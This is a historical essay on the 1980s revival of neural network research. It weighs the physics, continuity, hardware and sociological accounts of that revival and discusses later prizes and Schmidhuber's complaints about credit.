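According to Quanta Magazine, Hopfield's 1982 paper "reinvigorated" the study of neural networks. In 1988 Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld similarly wrote that networks had become legitimate as soon as a distinguished physicist took them up, whereas most earlier work had come from "somewhat suspect psychologists and neurobiologists". The engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen estimated that Hopfield and his early converts had brought in about a third of the people in the field by the start of 1986, before the San Diego books appeared.

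Hopfield's reputation did much to draw attention to his work. In 1981 Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker circulated a report explaining that a network with symmetric connections has an energy function, but when they published it in 1983 it attracted far less attention than Hopfield's work. Hopfield told Olazaran that physicists would take a paper of his seriously when they might not have read the same paper by somebody else. But he thought the mathematics mattered too, because symmetric weights let researchers prove what a network would do instead of only simulating it.

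Olazaran rejects the view that physicists made the field acceptable. He argues that they came because Hopfield, Hinton, Rumelhart and others had already made their discoveries, so their arrival was a result of the revival. His argument is convincing for the crowds of 1987 and 1988 but less so for the early meetings. The American Institute of Physics brought 60 people to a neural network conference in Santa Barbara in 1985, a year before the books came out. Its second conference, at Snowbird in Utah in April 1986, had 160 participants and had to turn applicants away.

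The physics account explains why the field became respectable better than it explains where its methods came from. A Hopfield network has no hidden units and stores few memories. In 1986 Hopfield and David Tank caused excitement by applying one to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities. Later evaluations were much more critical, and in 1987 Richard Durbin and Willshaw reported better results with a different kind of network. Backpropagation, which trains nearly all of today's systems, did not come from the physics of magnets. Hinton built on Hopfield's work in the Boltzmann machine, which led to pre-training with restricted Boltzmann machines, but engineers soon found they could do without this pre-training. In his Nobel Prize interview, Hinton says his first thought on hearing the news was that he doesn't do physics, and describes himself as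 "really a psychologist".

### The researchers who never stopped

Hopfield also told Olazaran that there were, relatively speaking, no theorists in neural biology when he took it up in the late 1970s. Olazaran comments that Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg would have disagreed. They had already modelled how the connections from one sheet of nerve cells to another could arrange themselves into an orderly map. Kohonen turned this idea into a learning algorithm in the early 1980s. Grossberg was using units with S-shaped responses in 1976, and Amari and Fukushima were working in Japan. A quarter of the researchers in the 1990 survey had entered the field before 1984. On this view, there was nothing to revive, because neural network research had moved from AI into neuroscience and psychology.

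Some historians trace the continuity much further back. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, quote Margaret Boden, a historian of cognitive science, who said connectionism was conceived in the 1740s, when David Hartley proposed that thinking depends on associations in the brain. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, regard deep learning as a return to cybernetics, the study in the 1940s and 1950s of machines that use their errors as input to correct themselves. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, later said he chose the term partly to avoid association with cybernetics.

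But although these researchers supplied many of the revival's ideas, they had little contact with one another and little influence on AI. Widrow, who had published the error-correcting rule with Hoff in 1960, spent the 1970s and early 1980s on adaptive filters for signals. When a speaker at the 1986 Snowbird conference remarked that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, nobody recognised him until he raised his hand. Two years later he was president of the International Neural Network Society.

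### Faster computers and more data

The fourth account treats the 1980s as a false start. About 1,500 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego in 1987, and the following year a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, partly to find out whether networks worked better than conventional methods. According to the Golden Goose Award profile, computers were too slow for large networks, and small networks trained on little data were not good enough for realistic uses.

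A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when Krizhevsky presented the ImageNet result in 2012, Fei-Fei Li asked LeCun whether the winning network was fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun replied it was exactly the same. If LeCun was right, the computers and the data had made the difference, as this account holds.

In 1987 Sejnowski tried to predict when computers would be fast enough to simulate the brain. He estimated that this would take at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. The cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years, and at that rate such a machine would cost $3 million by about 2015. The breakthrough, Krizhevsky's network, came near that date but needed much less computing power. The two graphics processors that trained it could together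 do at most about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, about 1/300 of Sejnowski's figure.

Hardware cannot explain the revival of the 1980s in the same way. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert pointed out that the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was right about the smallest demonstrations. The exclusive-or network had seven adjustable numbers and learned after 2,232 presentations of its training examples. At 100 arithmetic operations for each presentation, that is about 220,000 operations, which a large computer of 1970 could do in a few seconds. But one of NETtalk's training runs took about 12 hours on a VAX minicomputer. Only the most powerful machines of 1970 could have matched that, and Hinton had nothing like them at Edinburgh. By the mid-1980s, a psychology laboratory could leave a network training overnight.

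Papert preferred a cultural explanation. He thought connectionism benefited from public awareness of supercomputers with many processors, the prestige of biology, and a general turn away from "hard-edged rationalism" towards holistic thinking. He may be right, but he gave no evidence that anyone became a connectionist for these reasons.

Rothschild objects to the hardware account even for recent AI. He argues that computing power and data "would have counted for little" if researchers had not worked out how to turn language, image generation and games into problems with a target to learn from.

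Citation records also suggest that neural networks had overtaken symbolic AI well before the hardware arrived. For the English version of *Neurons spike back*, Cardon and colleagues collected about 106,000 connectionist and 65,500 symbolic publications and compared how many from each group were cited in later work. The symbolic approach dominated from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Connectionism was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s, more than ten years before anyone trained deep networks on graphics processors.

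Their search terms make this date less reliable than it looks. They counted any paper that mentions an "artificial neural network", including those by engineers who merely used one, but did not search for "connectionism" or "parallel distributed processing", the psychologists' own names for their work. The symbolic collection includes papers on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Enthusiasm for these collapsed around 1990, which would have helped connectionism overtake the symbolic approach even if connectionism had not grown.

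Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 authors cited most often in papers that mention artificial intelligence, linking authors cited in the same papers. The map has two clusters, with Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun at the centre of the connectionist one. This supports the San Diego account, but the team collected the papers in 2018, so the map also reflects the later fame of backpropagation.

### How the participants' story took shape

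In a 1996 article, Olazaran examined what he called the official history, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. He argued that this version took hold because supporters of the symbolic approach were establishing their field and needed to justify their control of money and posts. After the revival, neural network researchers rewrote the history.

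Olazaran's method comes from sociologists of science who hold that experimental results can always be interpreted in more than one way, and that a controversy ends when one side gathers enough allies and resources. In his thesis he applied this to the parity network of 1986, which needed 45,200 presentations to learn to tell whether the number of active inputs was odd or even. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams counted this as a success. Minsky and Papert said in 1988 that they could not tell whether the result was good or bad. Their criticism resembled the one they had made in 1969, but this time it did not stop research on neural networks.

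Allies and money help explain the revival, but the available methods had also changed. In 1969 nobody had a practical way to train hidden units, and by 1988 anyone with a small computer could try one. Later results were less open to interpretation, because competitors in the ImageNet contest labelled the same photographs and the organisers counted the errors.

Guest and Martin question whether the revival and the later boom belong to the same story. They divide connectionism at about 2010. Before then, scientists used networks mainly to understand what their theories implied. They cite McClelland, who wrote in 2009 that a good fit never proves that a model is the true explanation of the data. Since 2010, many researchers who use networks to study the brain have made prediction the goal. Guest and Martin apply this division only to science, which they separate from the use of networks in engineering.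 The division is rough, since Sejnowski and Rosenberg had built NETtalk as a working system in 1986, but it weakens the idea that the revival was a false start. The San Diego group mostly wanted to explain how people read, speak and remember, so slow sales of neural network products in 1990 did not mean the group had failed.

Chauvet sees a 30-year cycle in which early success leads to philosophical criticism and then to difficulties, and dates the criticism to 1958, 1988 and 2018. The first date is wrong, because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published that critique in 1965. The pattern also implies stagnation after 2018, which has not happened.

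### Without San Diego

San Diego rejected Hinton before it hired him, so he could easily have gone elsewhere. Backpropagation would have been developed without him, since Werbos, Parker and LeCun all developed versions of it independently. Hopfield came to neural networks through neuroscience meetings at MIT and did not depend on the San Diego group.

Another route to practical image recognition began in physics. Hopfield was a consultant at Bell Laboratories, where Larry Jackel and Richard Howard built a chip with 22 of his model neurons. Jackel's department later hired LeCun, whose networks were reading handwritten postcodes by 1989. LeCun had spent a year with Hinton by then, but he had worked out his own form of backpropagation before they met. In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks on graphics processors in 2010 and won image recognition contests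 in 2011, a year before Krizhevsky's result. Deep learning for images would therefore probably have arrived at about the same time without the work in San Diego.

Linnainmaa, Werbos and Parker each described backpropagation without starting a movement, so discovering the method was not enough to bring about the revival of the 1980s. Without the San Diego group's *Parallel Distributed Processing* books and their demonstrations, the revival would probably have come a few years later, mostly among physicists and engineers, and psychologists might have had little part in it.

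Language is the hardest case to judge. The family-trees network and Elman's next-word predictor both came from members of the group, and Bengio's team cited both Hinton and Elman. Backpropagation had independent discoverers, but it is difficult to name one for either of these networks. Somebody working on speech recognition might have thought of learning features for words, since the statistical models of the time clearly needed them. But the Boltzmann machine would probably not exist in its present form if Hinton and Sejnowski had not met at the San Diego workshop of 1979.

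### Who won the prizes

Prize committees have divided the credit in much the same way as the historians.

| Award | Recipients | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rumelhart Prize, 2001 | Hinton | Contributions to the theory of human cognition |
| Turing Award, 2018 | Bengio, Hinton and LeCun | Making deep neural networks a critical part of computing |
| Brain Prize, 2024 | Larry Abbott, Sejnowski and Haim Sompolinsky | Theories and models of how the brain works |
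| Golden Goose Award, 2024 | Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart | The parallel distributed processing framework |
| Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 | Hopfield and Hinton | Discoveries that enable machine learning with neural networks |

The Golden Goose Award honours US government-funded research that later proved unexpectedly useful, and it is the only one of the five awards to recognise the San Diego researchers as a group. The Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, went to three people who built deep learning as a technology. The Transmitter's *Theoretical and computational neuroscientists net 2024 Brain Prize* (2024) notes that all three winners of the Brain Prize trained as physicists.

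Rumelhart was once advised to patent backpropagation. According to the Golden Goose Award profile, he retired from Stanford in 1998, when Pick's disease, a form of dementia similar to Alzheimer's, became disabling. He died in 2011, before the later awards, and Nobel rules do not allow the committee to choose someone who has already died.

Robert Glushko, a former student of Rumelhart's, conceived the Rumelhart Prize in 2001, while Rumelhart was still alive. Hinton was its first recipient, and Smolensky, Elman, McClelland and Jordan, also members of the San Diego group, won it in the next 14 years. Cognitive scientists evidently value the group's work highly, but the prize is a less independent judgement than the others because a former student of Rumelhart's conceived it and McClelland chaired the selection committee for years.

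When Hinton won the Nobel Prize, he asked where to send Sejnowski's half, because the two had an old agreement to share any such award. In the Nobel Prize interview, Hinton says Sejnowski refused it because the award also covered later work in which Sejnowski had been less involved. They compromised by using half of Hinton's share to set up a prize in Sejnowski's name. The other half went to a Canadian organisation that trains people from Indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. Hinton adds that Sejnowski "could easily have been the third person named".

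The organisers of the NeurIPS conference, formerly NIPS, named the award the Sejnowski-Hinton Prize. The Canadian broadcaster CJME reported that it was originally worth US$10,000 a year, for teams of two or more researchers under 40 who propose a new theory of how the brain works. NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025) names the first winners as Lillicrap, Cownden, Tweed and Akerman, for their 2016 paper on feedback alignment. Oxford's Department of Pharmacology, where Lillicrap and Akerman did their part of the work, credits the paper with helping to establish a new field of biologically plausible learning rules.

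### Schmidhuber's complaint

Schmidhuber, who developed long short-term memory with Hochreiter, has argued for more than a decade that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio take credit for other people's work. He attacked their 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning and later their Turing Award, and in December 2024 he published a report called *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism*.

Schmidhuber's main examples are older than the San Diego group. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Ukraine, published a way to train networks with several layers. Each unit computed a simple polynomial of its inputs, and they fitted these polynomials by statistical regression. They kept the units that did best on separate data, used those units' outputs as inputs to the next layer, and repeated the process. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In 1972 Amari published a network that learned to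 store patterns as stable states, ten years before Hopfield. Schmidhuber also lists his own group's work, including a form of pre-training from 1991 and Cireşan's contest victories.

LeCun told the *New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and claimed credit he did not deserve. Hinton answered at more length on Reddit in 2020. He repeated that his group had not invented backpropagation but had shown what it could learn, and added that they had not known the method's history when they first published. He also thought it unwise to debate credit with Schmidhuber in public because it only encouraged him.

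Schmidhuber is largely right about the dates. The charge of plagiarism is harder to support, because there is no sign that Hinton or Rumelhart had read Ivakhnenko or Linnainmaa. Schmidhuber replies that authors who learn of earlier work must credit it afterwards, even if they first omitted it innocently. The 2015 review only partly met that standard. It said that several groups had discovered backpropagation independently, and it cited Werbos and Parker but not Linnainmaa or Ivakhnenko.

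Schmidhuber's argument also includes little about influence. Amari's network stored patterns much as Hopfield's did, but Amari did not describe it with an energy function. Hopfield's energy function drew physicists to the field, and Hinton and Sejnowski built on it. Two of the researchers Schmidhuber defends have since won major awards, Fukushima the Franklin Institute's Bower Award in 2021 and Amari the Kyoto Prize in 2025.
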